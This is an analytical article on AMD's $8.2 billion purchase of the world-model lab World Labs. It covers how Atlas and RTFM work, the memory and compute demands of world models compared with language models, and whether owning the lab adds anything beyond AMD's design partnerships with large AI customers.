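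Other deals by AMD and Nvidia match each other more closely. Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, which designs chips for fast inference, and hired its top executives in a $20 billion deal. AMD bought Taalas, which works in the same field. The nearest match for World Labs may be Reflection AI, a maker of open models. Nvidia already backs it and was discussing a takeover or a larger investment in October, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

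As of 4 December, Nvidia still hoped to complete the Hugging Face purchase in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve it, so AMD will own World Labs for at least some months before Nvidia could own Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that about $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's shareholders and up to $1 billion to an employee retention programme. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that Huang's brief departure from Nvidia in November had not derailed the plan. The Justice Department may be a bigger obstacle. Stan, citing Reuters, reports that officials are asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of "a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt rivals.

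### What AMD has said about supplying models

AMD's own statements partly support the analysts' view. Su told Bloomberg that AMD would expand its contribution of open and proprietary models, which customers could use, and that the research would inform chip design. In its August announcement about Taalas, AMD (2026) quoted Vamsi Boppana, who leads its AI group, as saying the company was "building a full-stack AI platform". Pant and Sharma were therefore describing a strategy that AMD had already stated in public, and using research to inform chip design is part of that strategy.

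The analysts went further than Su in predicting what World Labs would do for that strategy. Pant spoke of ready-to-use models, and Sharma of platforms like Nvidia's. Su did not name any model that AMD would package with its accelerators or promise a rival to Isaac or GR00T. She also did not say which models would be open, a choice that matters a good deal for sales. If AMD lets anyone download and run Atlas, robot companies may adopt it faster, but they can also run it on Nvidia's GPUs. If AMD keeps Atlas proprietary or makes it work only on Instinct GPUs, customers have a reason to buy those GPUs, but most robot developers already use Nvidia's and might ignore Atlas.

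Nvidia takes a middle course between these choices by giving away many of its models and earning its money from the chips on which they run best. AMD could do the same by releasing open models that work on any accelerator but are fastest and easiest to use on its own. That would take a lot of work on ROCm, much of it by people from outside World Labs.

A chipmaker that sells models can also compete with its customers. OpenAI and Meta buy AMD's accelerators to build their own models, and they might object if AMD offered a rival chatbot. World Labs is a safer purchase because its 3D scenes overlap less with what AMD's largest customers sell. But AMD is also adding models in a part of the market where it has few large customers so far.

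## Do world models need different hardware from language models?

World models need somewhat different hardware from language models. Both rely on the same arithmetic, but a world model does much more of it for every byte of parameters it reads. If a user is moving around in the generated world, the model also has to finish each frame on time and retain information about what was behind the user a minute ago. Meta and AMD's other large customers can tell AMD what hardware language models need, so World Labs' researchers add most to its knowledge where world models need something different.

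### How Marble, RTFM and Atlas work

Marble saves the scenes it generates so that they can be explored later, which most models of 3D spaces don't do, according to *Generated, Editable Virtual Spaces*. Marble stores each scene as Gaussian splats, which are soft-edged coloured blobs, each with its own position, shape and transparency. To display the scene, a computer works out where the blobs fall on the screen and blends them. World Labs' open-source software, Spark, does this on laptops, phones and virtual-reality headsets.

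Getting from a sentence to a scene can take several different programs. Matrix3D, a system for the same task that AMD has optimized for its own GPUs, goes through these steps:

1. An image model draws a 360-degree panorama from the user's description or picture.
2. A second model estimates how far away each point in the panorama is.
3. The software builds a rough surface from those distances and renders views of it along a camera path.
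4. A video model turns the rough views into a clean panoramic video.
5. The software converts the video into a 3D scene.

World Labs may do this differently in Marble, but the example gives an idea of the mixture of work.

According to World Labs' *RTFM* (2025), RTFM, short for Real-Time Frame Model, takes one or more pictures of a place and generates, frame by frame, what a camera would see from other positions, without using a 3D file. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. A transformer uses an operation called attention to compare each new piece of output with what came before. It keeps intermediate results for the earlier pieces in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

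RTFM uses earlier frames and this cache instead of a 3D model. Every frame has a position and a direction in space, so when the user turns back towards a doorway, the software fetches nearby frames and ignores the rest. World Labs ran RTFM on a single H100, an accelerator that Nvidia introduced in 2022.

Atlas works in a similar way but does more. It first encodes the user's pictures, each with its camera position, into what World Labs calls a spatial context. The user then chooses a new camera position. Atlas generates the new view by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing some of it at each step until a picture is left. It can then use this picture when generating later ones. Atlas can take in more than a hundred pictures of a place and make up to a minute of video at 1440p. It can also produce depth maps, which it turns into Gaussian splats, the format Marble uses. World Labs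 plans to build future versions of Marble on Atlas.

A language model also works through a sequence, but it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has to choose each one before starting the next. Atlas produces a whole picture at a time. Video models also divide pictures into tokens, which are small patches, but a chip can work on all the patches of a picture at once. It repeats this for every denoising step.

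### Atlas's published results

World Labs published two comparisons when it introduced Atlas. In the first, each model received one picture and instructions for one to three camera movements, and outside raters judged which of two videos followed the instructions better. They preferred Atlas to MiniMax H3 in 75% of votes, to Gemini Omni Flash in 81%, to Happy Horse 1.1 in 86%, to FLUX 3 in 93% and to Seedance 2.5 in 94%.

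Atlas had an advantage in this test because it received the camera's path as exact coordinates. The other models do not accept coordinates, so they received a description in words. World Labs acknowledged that more elaborate prompts might have helped some of them. The result would still matter to a film-maker who needs a precise camera path, but it does not show that Atlas makes better video in general.

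The second comparison tested 3D reconstruction. Each model received several pictures with their camera positions and had to predict the 3D position of the point shown at each pixel. Across seven datasets, Atlas had an average relative error of 2.5%, against 2.9% for the best of five specialised models and 4.8% for the worst. Its lead varied a lot between datasets. On one set of indoor scenes, its error was 0.65%, against 1.05% for the next best model. On KITTI, a set of street scenes recorded from a car, its error was 6.00%, against 6.02% for the next best. On Tanks and Temples, one of the specialised models beat it, with an error of 4.0% against Atlas's 4.2%.

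World Labs ran the five specialised models itself, so it could test them all in the same way, but it also chose the settings and had an interest in the outcome. Radiance Fields' *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas* points out that all the published figures are World Labs' own, and SiliconANGLE wrote that the real test would come when users could try to repeat them. Neither comparison measured speed, memory use or power, so they are little help to a chip designer.

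### Whether arithmetic or memory sets the limit

Whether arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth holds a chip back depends on the task's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the chip does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Engineers use this number in the roofline rule, so called because its graph slopes upwards and then goes flat:

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

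*Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) calls the corner of the graph the ridge point. Memory bandwidth limits performance below that intensity, and arithmetic speed limits it above.

AMD's MI455X, the accelerator in its Helios racks, can do 20.1 quadrillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and move 23.3 terabytes a second to and from memory, according to AMD. Its ridge point is therefore:

20.1 quadrillion ÷ 23.3 trillion ≈ 863 operations per byte

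Suppose this chip runs a language model with 100 billion parameters of one byte each, all of which the model uses for every token. To produce a token for a single user, the chip has to read all 100 gigabytes. It does about two operations with each parameter, a multiplication and an addition, so the intensity is 2:

attainable speed = 23.3 trillion × 2 ≈ 47 trillion operations a second

This is 0.2% of the chip's peak. The user gets at most 233 tokens a second, and more arithmetic circuits would not make the model faster.

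Now suppose a world model of the same size generates a short piece of video. *StreamDiffusionV2* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a live video system that processes four frames at a time, or 1,560 tokens at 480p. The chip can read each parameter once and use it for all 1,560 tokens, so it performs 3,120 operations per byte read. That is well above the ridge point, so arithmetic limits the speed. One denoising step needs 312 trillion operations, which take about 15.5 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed, and four steps take about 62 milliseconds.

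Serving many users at once, called batching, helps the language model a great deal because the chip reads the parameters once to produce a token for every user. If the chip had nothing else to read, it would reach the ridge point with about 430 users. But it also has to read a separate KV cache for each user. If each cache takes up 2 gigabytes, the 432 gigabytes of memory on an MI455X can hold the model and the caches of 166 users.

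| Task | Operations | Bytes read | Operations per byte | Share of peak speed | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A token for one user | 0.2 trillion | 100 GB | 2 | 0.2% | Memory |
| A token for each of 166 users | 33 trillion | 432 GB | 77 | 9% | Memory |
| A denoising step for four video frames | 312 trillion | 100 GB | 3,120 | 100% | Arithmetic |

(The first row leaves out the single user's cache, and none of the rows includes the arithmetic for attention.)

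Batching barely helps the world model. A second viewer adds another 1,560 tokens of work for arithmetic circuits that are already busy, so each step takes twice as long. Four frames last 133 milliseconds at 30 frames a second, so the chip could serve at most two viewers of this model. It could serve 166 users of the language model at about 54 tokens a second each. With a 14-billion-parameter world model, closer in size to today's open video models, it could serve about 15 viewers.

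Measurements of language models are consistent with this. *AMMA* (2026) found that attention for a single request used over 90% of an H100's memory bandwidth and under 5% of its arithmetic capacity. In *PAPI* (2025), batching requests from more than 32 users made arithmetic the bottleneck for the layers that multiply by the model's parameters, but memory remained the bottleneck for attention. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) reports that memory also limited attention in every model it covers, and *SLIM* (2026) reports the same for batches of 256.

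Language models also have a phase that uses hardware more like video generation does. Before answering, the model processes all the tokens in the user's prompt together, which often requires heavy arithmetic, as *PackInfer* (2026) explains. Customers with long prompts and short answers therefore already need some of the same hardware capabilities that world models require.

### Measurements of video models

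Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025) timed seven open video models on an H100 in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, concentrating on Wan 2.1. They calculated that the chip's arithmetic speed, rather than its memory bandwidth, limits Wan 2.1's attention layers above about 295 tokens and its other main layers above about 590. A clip of a few seconds has tens of thousands of tokens. The largest version of Wan 2.1, with 14 billion parameters, took 1,875 seconds to make an 81-frame clip in 50 denoising steps. The time grew roughly with the square of the number of frames, because attention compares every token with every other.

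A different chip gives a useful check. According to *Inferix* (2025), the same model needs about 6,800 seconds for a five-second video on an H20, an accelerator that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100 but only about 15% of its peak arithmetic speed. It took 3.6 times as long, which makes sense only if arithmetic was the limit. (The two tests may not have used exactly the same settings.)

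This analysis applies to clips that a user orders and waits for. It is less clear whether compute or memory limits live video. Feng and colleagues calculated that their four-frame chunks reach only 0.84 of the H100's ridge point, so memory would be the limit. Their calculation includes memory traffic that the worked example leaves out, such as the KV cache and the intermediate results that the chip writes and rereads. By their formula, the parameters account for only about a fifth of the bytes.

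The result also depends on comparing the memory bandwidth achieved in practice, 1.5 terabytes a second, with the H100's theoretical peak for arithmetic. Delavande and colleagues found that Wan 2.1 reaches only about 46% of that peak. If the short chunks do no better, the ratio rises from 0.84 to about 1.8 and arithmetic becomes the limit again. Live video is probably close enough to the ridge point that a designer has to consider both memory bandwidth and arithmetic.

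Nor is it clear which way live video will move. Feng and colleagues expect memory to matter more, partly because newer models compress video into fewer tokens. Wan 2.2 uses a quarter as many as Wan 2.1, which lowers the ratio in their calculation to about 0.2. But customers may use the savings for sharper pictures. In 2025 World Labs estimated that an interactive 4K stream at 60 frames a second would require more than 100,000 tokens a second with ordinary video architectures. For a model with 14 billion parameters and four denoising steps, that comes to:

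100,000 × 2 × 14 billion × 4 ≈ 11 quadrillion operations a second

One viewer would use more than half the peak speed of an MI455X. Chip designers have to guess whether the models of 2030 will use few tokens or many, and people building such models could give them useful advice. *Measured from the feed* (2026) estimates the future computing needs of AI video. It assumes that arithmetic will remain the limiting factor and warns that its method would fail if memory bandwidth became the limit instead.

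### Deadlines and memory in a live world

A live world running at 30 frames a second needs a new frame every 33 milliseconds. It has to respond to what the user has just done, whereas an operator that makes clips overnight can collect requests into large batches. Feng and colleagues calculated that a fairly small model, with 1.3 billion parameters, would take 5.3 seconds to show its first frame on an H100 if it processed 81 frames together. Their system processed four frames at a time and showed its first frame in under half a second.

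Short chunks make it harder to spread the work over several chips. The usual methods give each chip some of the tokens, so the chips must exchange results in every layer of the model. Feng and colleagues measured 40 to 120 milliseconds of delay from these exchanges, longer than a frame lasts. They cut the delay by a factor of 20 to 40 by dividing the model's layers among the chips instead, like stations on an assembly line. Four H100s then ran a 14-billion-parameter model at up to 58 frames a second. For a live world, the delay in each exchange between chips can therefore matter more than the bandwidth that chipmakers advertise.

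Li and Chen (2026), in *Stateful Worlds, Stateless Elasticity*, measured an interactive world model, Matrix-Game 2.0, on an Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card. Each user's KV caches took up 5.3 gigabytes, so the card's 32 gigabytes would hold four or five users. Li and Chen concluded that the card would run out of memory before computing power. But the model generates 12 frames at a time, and at full quality each set took 376 of the 400 milliseconds available, even with a single user. They also found that batching users helped little.

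They also found that Matrix-Game 2.0 rewrote 71 to 78% of the main part of its cache at every step, whereas a language model only adds a little to its cache with each token. Cheap memory that is slow to write, such as flash, might hold a language model's history but would be a poor choice for Matrix-Game 2.0. Li and Chen expect RTFM to behave more like a language model, because it stores frames once and then selects from them, but they did not test it.

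Remembering a long stretch of video takes a lot of memory. In *Quant VideoGen* (2026), the cache for five seconds of 480p video took up about 34 gigabytes, more than the 27 gigabytes of the model itself. At the same rate, a minute would need about 408 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of an MI455X. World Labs estimated that a world that lasts for an hour or more would need a context of well over 100 million tokens. With as much cache per token as in *Quant VideoGen*, that would take about 89 terabytes for one user, nearly three times the 31 terabytes in a whole Helios rack.

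Nobody will build hardware for that, so researchers look for ways to store or read less. RTFM fetches only the frames near the user, and *WorldKV* (2026) similarly selects old cache entries by camera viewpoint. *Quant VideoGen* stores the cache in 2-bit numbers. In Li and Chen's tests, such approximations changed how the world developed, which matters for a robotics experiment that somebody wants to repeat exactly, though a game player may not notice.

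Live worlds are expensive as long as each user occupies most of a chip. According to Li and Chen, World Labs gives every user of RTFM a dedicated H100, and another company, Odyssey, says its infrastructure costs $1 to $2 per user-hour. Better scheduling can reduce the waste. *TurboServe* (2026) describes software that changes the number of GPUs as viewers come and go. In one test, it cost less than 1% more than a scheduler that knew all the arrivals in advance.

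### Graphics, physics and robots

World models often work alongside ordinary graphics software, which AMD's data-centre accelerators are poorly equipped to run. The MI455X does not support Vulkan, a standard interface that many 3D programs use to draw on a GPU. AMD lists circuits for decoding video but none for encoding it, which a service must do before streaming frames to a user. AMD can still sell to world-model companies despite these gaps, because another chip can encode the video and the user's device can render Marble's splats. The gaps matter more to a robot developer who wants to run a conventional simulator and a world model on the same accelerator.

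Physics simulators need different arithmetic. Much of the work of finding points of contact and calculating forces is irregular, so the matrix circuits that supply most of an accelerator's peak speed are of limited use. AMD has been moving away from 64-bit arithmetic, the most precise kind. It says the older MI355X could do 78.6 trillion 64-bit operations a second, and the MI455X can do 5 trillion. The drop matters mainly to scientists, for whom AMD makes a separate chip, the MI430X. Robot simulators on GPUs mostly use 32-bit numbers, which the MI455X processes twice as fast as the MI355X.

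A robot's onboard computer has much tighter limits because it runs on a battery. If its memory delivers 250 gigabytes a second, a 5-billion-parameter control model in a 4-bit format takes at least 10 milliseconds for each pass, so if it needs 50 denoising steps, it would take at least half a second to decide on a movement. Developers therefore train a "student" model to reproduce in a few steps what the original model does in many. AMD's *Bridging the Last Mile* describes doing this with a 5-billion-parameter video model for consumer chips, and Nvidia did it with one of its Cosmos models to simulate surgical robots in real time on a single workstation GPU.

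Small chips can already do some of this work. Sleeping Robots' *Running HY-World 2.0 on Strix Halo* describes how a hobbyist reconstructed 3D scenes on an AMD processor with built-in graphics. Each scene contained about 60,000 splats in a file of roughly 4 megabytes.

### How much one design can serve both

World Labs itself has supplied some of the best evidence that world models do not need special hardware. In its post on Atlas, the company says that transformers consist mainly of large matrix multiplications and suit modern hardware well. It also says that Atlas can use several techniques developed for serving language models, including KV caches and splitting the stages of a request among different machines. *Inferix* likewise recommends borrowing methods from language models to store, move and compress the caches of world models.

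Existing chips also run world models without special features. AMD has published instructions for running HunyuanWorld-Voyager, a world model from another lab, on a single MI300X, an accelerator it introduced in 2023. Hardware needs differ even less for training than for inference, because developers train both kinds of model on many examples at once, which makes heavy use of a chip's capacity for arithmetic.

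AMD's and Nvidia's chips have nearly the same balance between compute and memory bandwidth. Nvidia's Rubin can do 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Jon Peddie Research, and its memory bandwidth is 22 terabytes a second, according to XPU.pub. That gives a ridge point of about 795 operations per byte, compared with 863 for AMD's MI455X. Nvidia has had world-model researchers for years, and if they asked for a very different balance, Nvidia did not build it into Rubin.

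Language models may also be starting to use hardware more as video models do. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens and a large one checks them in a single pass, so the chip uses each parameter several times. AMD used this technique to speed up a language model on the MI355X. Some researchers are also building diffusion language models, which work on a block of tokens at once. If these methods spread, AMD would have reason to make its chips faster at arithmetic whether or not world models succeed.

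AMD knew about many of these demands before the purchase. In its technical description of the MI455X, AMD wrote that memory capacity, bandwidth and data movement increasingly hold AI back, and mentioned video and 3D models as a complication for data centres. The chip has 50% more memory than the MI355X and nearly three times the bandwidth.

### What World Labs could change

Buying World Labs is unlikely to change the basic design of AMD's large accelerators. World models and language models both need matrix circuits and fast memory, and AMD's biggest orders come from companies that run language models. AMD is also unlikely to add ray-tracing circuits for robot simulation, since most buyers would not use them and AMD already sells graphics cards that have them.

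The lab could have more influence on how the chip connects to slower memory. If world models store many old frames and fetch them by location, most of those frames can sit in the cheaper memory attached to the CPU. The link between the CPU and an MI455X carries 128 gigabytes a second in each direction, so fetching 5 gigabytes of old frames would take about 40 milliseconds, longer than one frame lasts. World Labs knows how often its models fetch frames and how far ahead they can predict which ones they will need. AMD could use that information to work out whether a faster link was worth its cost.

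It could also help decide how AMD divides a chip among users. Software can already split an MI455X into up to eight parts with 54 gigabytes of memory each, a feature AMD designed for cloud customers. This might suit live worlds, with one or a few users per part, if an eighth of the chip can produce each frame in time. World Labs can test this now with Atlas. It could also measure how much delay between chips its models tolerate and whether a video encoder would be worth including.

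The lab could also help AMD choose number formats. Real-time video systems often use 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, which can reduce quality somewhat, as *ReGenVC* (2026) notes. The MI455X is twice as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. A small error in a language model may change a word, but in a world model it may move a wall slightly each time the user looks away. If Atlas's geometry stays accurate with 4-bit numbers, AMD can devote more of a future chip to 4-bit circuits. If not, AMD would want to know before it finalizes the design for 2029 or 2030.

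For robots, World Labs could affect AMD's smaller chips more than its large ones. AMD has to decide how much memory bandwidth to give a battery-powered processor, which depends on how small a useful world model can become. The SceniX team's experience with robot training would help with that decision, but World Labs has published much more about generating scenes in a data centre than about running models on a robot.

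## Did AMD need to own the lab, and was the price justified?

A critic could argue that AMD should have kept its existing stake in World Labs, paid the lab for specific research and spent the rest of the money on engineers. AMD had already worked with the lab's researchers since 2025, and much larger customers were telling it what their future models would need. It then paid $8.2 billion for a company of about 70 people that has not disclosed any revenue.

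That argument is persuasive about advice, which AMD can get from many companies it doesn't own. It is weaker about control, because a minority shareholder cannot decide what a lab's researchers work on next month.

### What AMD had before the purchase

*'AI is hobbled in efficiency'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Li has written that Su was an early investor in World Labs, presumably referring to the shares AMD's investment arm bought in the Series B round. When AMD announced its second investment in March 2026, it said the two companies were also working together on sales. They planned to run more of the lab's work on Instinct GPUs, with help from AMD's cloud partners.

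Li and Su had presented early results at CES in January. TMTPost's *AMD Unveils Faster AI Chip at CES Alongside Fei-Fei Li* reports Li as saying that the lab's 3D model was running on AMD's MI325X accelerator in less than a week, and that AMD's hardware and software had made it more than four times faster. The speedup is reported without a baseline. If the engineers compared the tuned program with their own first attempt on the same chip, a fourfold gain is good but not unusual, because a program newly moved to a GPU often leaves much of it idle. A fourfold lead over an Nvidia chip would be much more significant.

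Whatever the baseline was, the two companies achieved the gain as partners, so AMD didn't have to own World Labs to make the lab's models run well.

AMD also had other ways to learn about this kind of model. Luma AI, an independent company that makes video models, also appeared in AMD's CES keynote. Luma (2026) reports that by July, thousands of MI325X accelerators were serving its users' requests and AMD hardware was running every major Luma model. World Labs has not reported customer use on that scale for Marble or Atlas. AMD's own researchers were working on world models as well. The AMD developer blog describes Micro-World 2, which generates an interactive world in real time.

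### The agreements with OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic

AMD's largest AI customers have promised to install up to 14 gigawatts of its accelerators between them. They also do a lot of engineering with AMD.

| Customer | Announced | Planned size | Joint engineering | Stated input to chip design | Financial tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 6 GW | GPU software, testing Helios | MI400 and MI500 generations | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares |
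| Meta | February 2026 | Up to 6 GW | Helios, CPUs, software | A custom MI450 accelerator | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Up to 2 GW | Using Claude to improve AMD's software | None | AMD to invest up to $5 billion |

OpenAI's role in designing AMD's chips is the most serious problem for AMD's explanation of the World Labs purchase. According to CRN Asia's *AMD calls OpenAI ‘early design partner’ for MI450*, Su called OpenAI a "very early design partner" for the MI450 in June 2025 and said it had given AMD significant feedback on the requirements for next-generation training and inference. A year later, AMD wrote that OpenAI tells it early how models are changing, where bottlenecks are appearing and what future workloads will need. AMD said this had helped shape the MI400 generation and was continuing with the MI500.

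OpenAI already gives AMD almost exactly what AMD says it wants from World Labs, and it started sooner. Its advice is already going into the MI500, which World Labs almost certainly joined too late to change much. By July 2026, OpenAI's engineers had also had access to Helios systems for several months. They debug the machines with AMD's engineers and work with them on the software, down to the compiler.

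Meta's agreement covers CPUs as well as accelerators. AMD (2026) says the companies are aligning their plans for both, and that Meta will be a lead customer for two generations of EPYC processors, including one with features for particular workloads. Anthropic's joint work with AMD is on software, and AMD doesn't mention advice on future chips.

AMD's partnership with OpenAI has a cost, because OpenAI holds a warrant that lets it buy AMD shares at a fixed price of one cent each. Associated Press' *OpenAI and computer chip manufacturer AMD sign partnership for building AI infrastructure* (2025) put the potential stake at as much as 10% of AMD. At the $547 a share implied by the World Labs deal, 160 million shares would be worth about $88 billion, more than ten times what AMD paid for the lab.

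But OpenAI gets the shares only in stages, as it installs the accelerators and AMD's share price reaches set targets. AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, expected the agreement to bring in tens of billions of dollars in revenue (AMD, 2025). The warrant is best understood as a very large discount on chips, and the design advice comes with the sale.

OpenAI has also helped AMD design chips. In *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, Ferreira (2026) reports that this help condensed a year's worth of chip development into under five months. (PPA stands for power, performance and area, which engineers trade against each other when they lay out a chip.) If AI keeps shortening the design process, AMD will be able to commit to a design later. It will then have less need to predict workloads years ahead, and the lab's forecasts will be worth less.

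### Whose workloads are the better guide?

World Labs would use far less hardware than the three customers. If it used 10,000 accelerators, each taking 2.5 kilowatts including its share of the CPUs, networking and cooling, it would need 25 megawatts. The three customers' agreements add up to 560 times as much, so a 1% improvement for their language models would be worth more to AMD than doubling the speed of Atlas.

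Volume matters less for a forecast, because a new kind of model always starts small. But AMD could have asked several companies how world models use its chips and compared their answers, which would have been safer than relying on one lab with its own favourite methods. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic are not limited to chatbots. Meta published a world model, V-JEPA 2, in 2025 and tested it on robot arms. Luma knows what it costs to serve video to paying users.

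It is also unclear how far ahead any lab can predict how models will change. Su recalled on stage in 2025 that OpenAI's engineers had asked her for "lots and lots of flexibility because things change so much", CRN Asia reported. OpenAI knew more than almost anyone about where language models were going, yet it asked AMD not to bet too heavily on one kind of model. World Labs' researchers may well give the same advice, which would be sensible but not new to AMD.

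The main reason for AMD to want a second opinion is that its large customers have interests of their own. OpenAI is developing a chip with Broadcom, Meta designs accelerators called MTIA, and both also buy from Nvidia. They have reason to tell AMD what would make its next chip cheaper for them to use, but less reason to tell it about a change in their models that they hope to exploit first on their own hardware. Anthropic uses several companies' chips and says it wants to match each workload to the hardware that suits it, so AMD may hear mostly about the workloads for which Anthropic has already chosen AMD chips.

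World Labs no longer has a separate interest of this kind. It can tell AMD that a model doesn't work yet or runs badly on AMD's chips, without weakening its position in a negotiation.

### What ownership adds

The best argument for owning the lab is that AMD can now direct the lab's researchers' time. For example, the lab might have to retrain a large model several times over three months to find out whether Atlas works well enough with 4-bit numbers, and the answer might be no. An independent start-up preparing its next release would be reluctant to do this, even for a shareholder. AMD could pay for the experiment under a contract, but it would need a new agreement whenever the results raised another question.

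Daily contact with chip designers is also easier inside one company. An outside adviser under a confidentiality agreement sees only the parts of a design that AMD chooses to show, while an AMD employee can look at rejected versions and ask the architects why they rejected them. World Labs wanted this contact too, and gave "getting closer to the hardware" as one of its reasons for joining.

AMD's work with OpenAI weakens this argument. Engineers from the two companies already work side by side on hardware, and OpenAI has influenced two generations of accelerators despite confidentiality. But OpenAI can assign some of its thousands of employees to AMD for years, while a lab of 70 would have trouble sparing five.

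Few people have built large world models, and fewer have done it together. With $8.2 billion, AMD could in theory have paid 80 researchers $10 million a year each for ten years. But it would still have had to recruit them one by one and wait while they rebuilt the data and software that World Labs already had. Li's reputation should also help with recruiting, which matters because AI researchers have not usually thought of AMD as a place to do research.

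Ownership also lets AMD stop Nvidia from buying World Labs or working with it more closely, which a minority stake probably would not have done. Nvidia had already invested in the lab and made the chip that RTFM runs on. But Nvidia loses a possible partner more than a source of new knowledge, because it has its own world models and researchers and can read whatever World Labs publishes.

The size of Nvidia's stake is not public, nor is whether Nvidia still held it when the sale closed. Assuming Nvidia invested $100 million at a valuation of $6 billion, it would have owned about 1.7% of World Labs and received about 250,000 AMD shares, worth $137 million. An answer may come in February 2027, when large investors have to report the American shares they held at the end of December. If Nvidia has kept its AMD shares, they should appear in its report.

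### People who leave and customers who worry

AMD has bought a team whose members are free to resign. In a group of 70, losing five or six senior researchers could end a project, and the purchase has made it easier for them to leave. Some now own AMD shares that they may be able to sell, so they no longer depend on World Labs' success to become rich. They would also find it easy to raise money for a company of their own. *李飞飞挖的三个「坑」*, published by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, argued that the $8.2 billion price gives investors a benchmark for valuing every world-model company. A researcher who leaves to start one can cite that price to investors.

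Buyers often hold back part of the payment until key people have stayed for several years. They can also ask founders to promise not to compete. California, where World Labs is based, generally bans such promises for ordinary employees but allows them for owners who sell their shares in a business. AMD may therefore have a firmer hold on Li, Johnson and Mildenhall than on the researchers who work for them.

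Uber's experience shows the risk of owning a research lab. In December 2016 it bought Geometric Intelligence, an AI start-up with about 15 people, to form the core of a new lab. Gary Marcus, who had led the start-up, left within months, and Uber closed the lab in 2020 when it was cutting costs. The researchers had done respected work, but Uber didn't consider it essential to its business. AMD's purchase is larger and closer to its main business, but a chip company that needs to save money will probably cut long-term model research before it cuts its next accelerator.

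Customers may also become more careful about what they tell AMD. Atlas poses little threat to the large language-model companies, but it competes much more directly with Luma. Luma's engineers need AMD's help to make their models run fast. They may have to explain how those models work to get it, and might now worry that the explanation will reach Li's team. If Luma and similar companies share less, AMD could lose outside information about the workloads it bought World Labs to understand. AMD could reduce this risk by keeping the engineers who work with customers separate from the lab, but that would also limit what the lab learns.

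Such worries don't always stop a sale. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to use up to a million of Google's AI chips, although Google's Gemini models compete with Claude. Anthropic needed the capacity, and it could turn to Amazon or Nvidia if Google treated it badly. AMD's customers can also turn to other suppliers, which makes buying from AMD less risky but also makes it easier for them to leave.

### What other companies' experience suggests

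Google, for example, designs both models and chips. It began work on its Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, in 2013, after its engineers calculated that a few minutes of voice search a day per user could double the computing its data centres needed. The engineers knew which neural networks Google ran and designed the chip to run them. DeepMind, an AI lab that Google bought in 2014, later used TPUs to run AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

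Even so, Google did not foresee the next important kind of model. Its researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 and trained it on eight Nvidia GPUs. Google's chip engineers reported in 2021 that BERT, a transformer published in 2018, accounted for 28% of the work on their inference chips by 2020. BERT had not existed when they designed the first three generations of TPUs. The TPUs could run it because their matrix circuits were general enough, which is the same lesson OpenAI's engineers gave Su.

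Google also had an advantage that AMD lacks, because in-house researchers are a much better guide to chip demand when their own company will use the chips. For years, Google's products were nearly the whole market for TPUs, so when its researchers changed their models, demand for the chips changed too. But OpenAI and Meta will keep buying accelerators for language models even if World Labs changes Atlas.

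Nvidia is closer to AMD's position because it sells most of its accelerators to others. Its research groups have influenced its products, though not always successfully. Bill Dally, its chief scientist, co-wrote a 2015 paper showing that a neural network can often lose most of its connections without becoming less accurate. Five years later, Nvidia's A100 accelerator included circuits that could double the speed of matrix arithmetic if half the parameters were zero in a fixed pattern. The circuits worked, but developers have used them much less than Nvidia hoped, partly because preparing a model for them takes extra work and can make it less accurate.

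In-house research can reach a chip in about five years and still disappoint. Nvidia can absorb such mistakes because it has several hundred researchers working on many ideas, while AMD is relying on a smaller group.

When AMD bought Silo AI in 2024, it said the lab would speed up the development of models and software for its hardware (AMD, 2024). The public results have been models and software, and AMD has not publicly credited Silo AI with an accelerator feature. That doesn't count against the purchase, since AMD didn't buy Silo AI to redesign its chips, but AMD still has no successful example of what it now hopes to do with World Labs.

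The Chinese lab DeepSeek is the clearest example of how a chipmaker can learn from a lab it doesn't own. In May 2025 it published a paper with detailed advice for chip designers, based on training its V3 language model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs. For instance, DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers and found that the H800 kept too few digits when it added up the results of many multiplications. Its engineers worked around this by regularly moving partial sums to other circuits, which took time. They asked for chips that add more precisely and that can apply a separate scaling factor to each small block of numbers.

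Any chipmaker, including AMD, could read this advice for free. It is more specific than anything AMD or World Labs has said publicly about what future chips should do. Nvidia had already built block scaling into Blackwell, the generation after the H800. AMD, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others had published a shared standard for block-scaled number formats in 2023, so rival chipmakers and their customers were exchanging advice on these formats publicly.

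Public advice such as DeepSeek's has limits. The paper described problems with a chip already on sale, and DeepSeek chose which ones to include. Every competitor also got it on the same day. An in-house lab could give AMD similar advice a year or two earlier and keep it from Nvidia. That lead could be valuable for a chip that takes three or four years to develop, provided the advice is right.

### The price

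AMD paid a great deal for each of the lab's employees:

$8.2 billion ÷ 70 employees ≈ $117 million

AMD paid about $2.2 million in cash for each of Silo AI's 300 scientists and engineers. The closest comparison to the World Labs deal is OpenAI's 2025 purchase of io, the hardware start-up that the designer Jony Ive co-founded. That deal, also in stock, valued io at about $6.5 billion when it had around 55 employees, or about $118 million per employee. AMD's price for World Labs therefore had a precedent, but the precedent doesn't show that the price was justified.

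Price per employee is a crude measure because AMD also bought Marble, Atlas, the software behind them and whatever cash the lab had left. If $800 million remained from the February funding round, AMD paid $7.4 billion for everything else.

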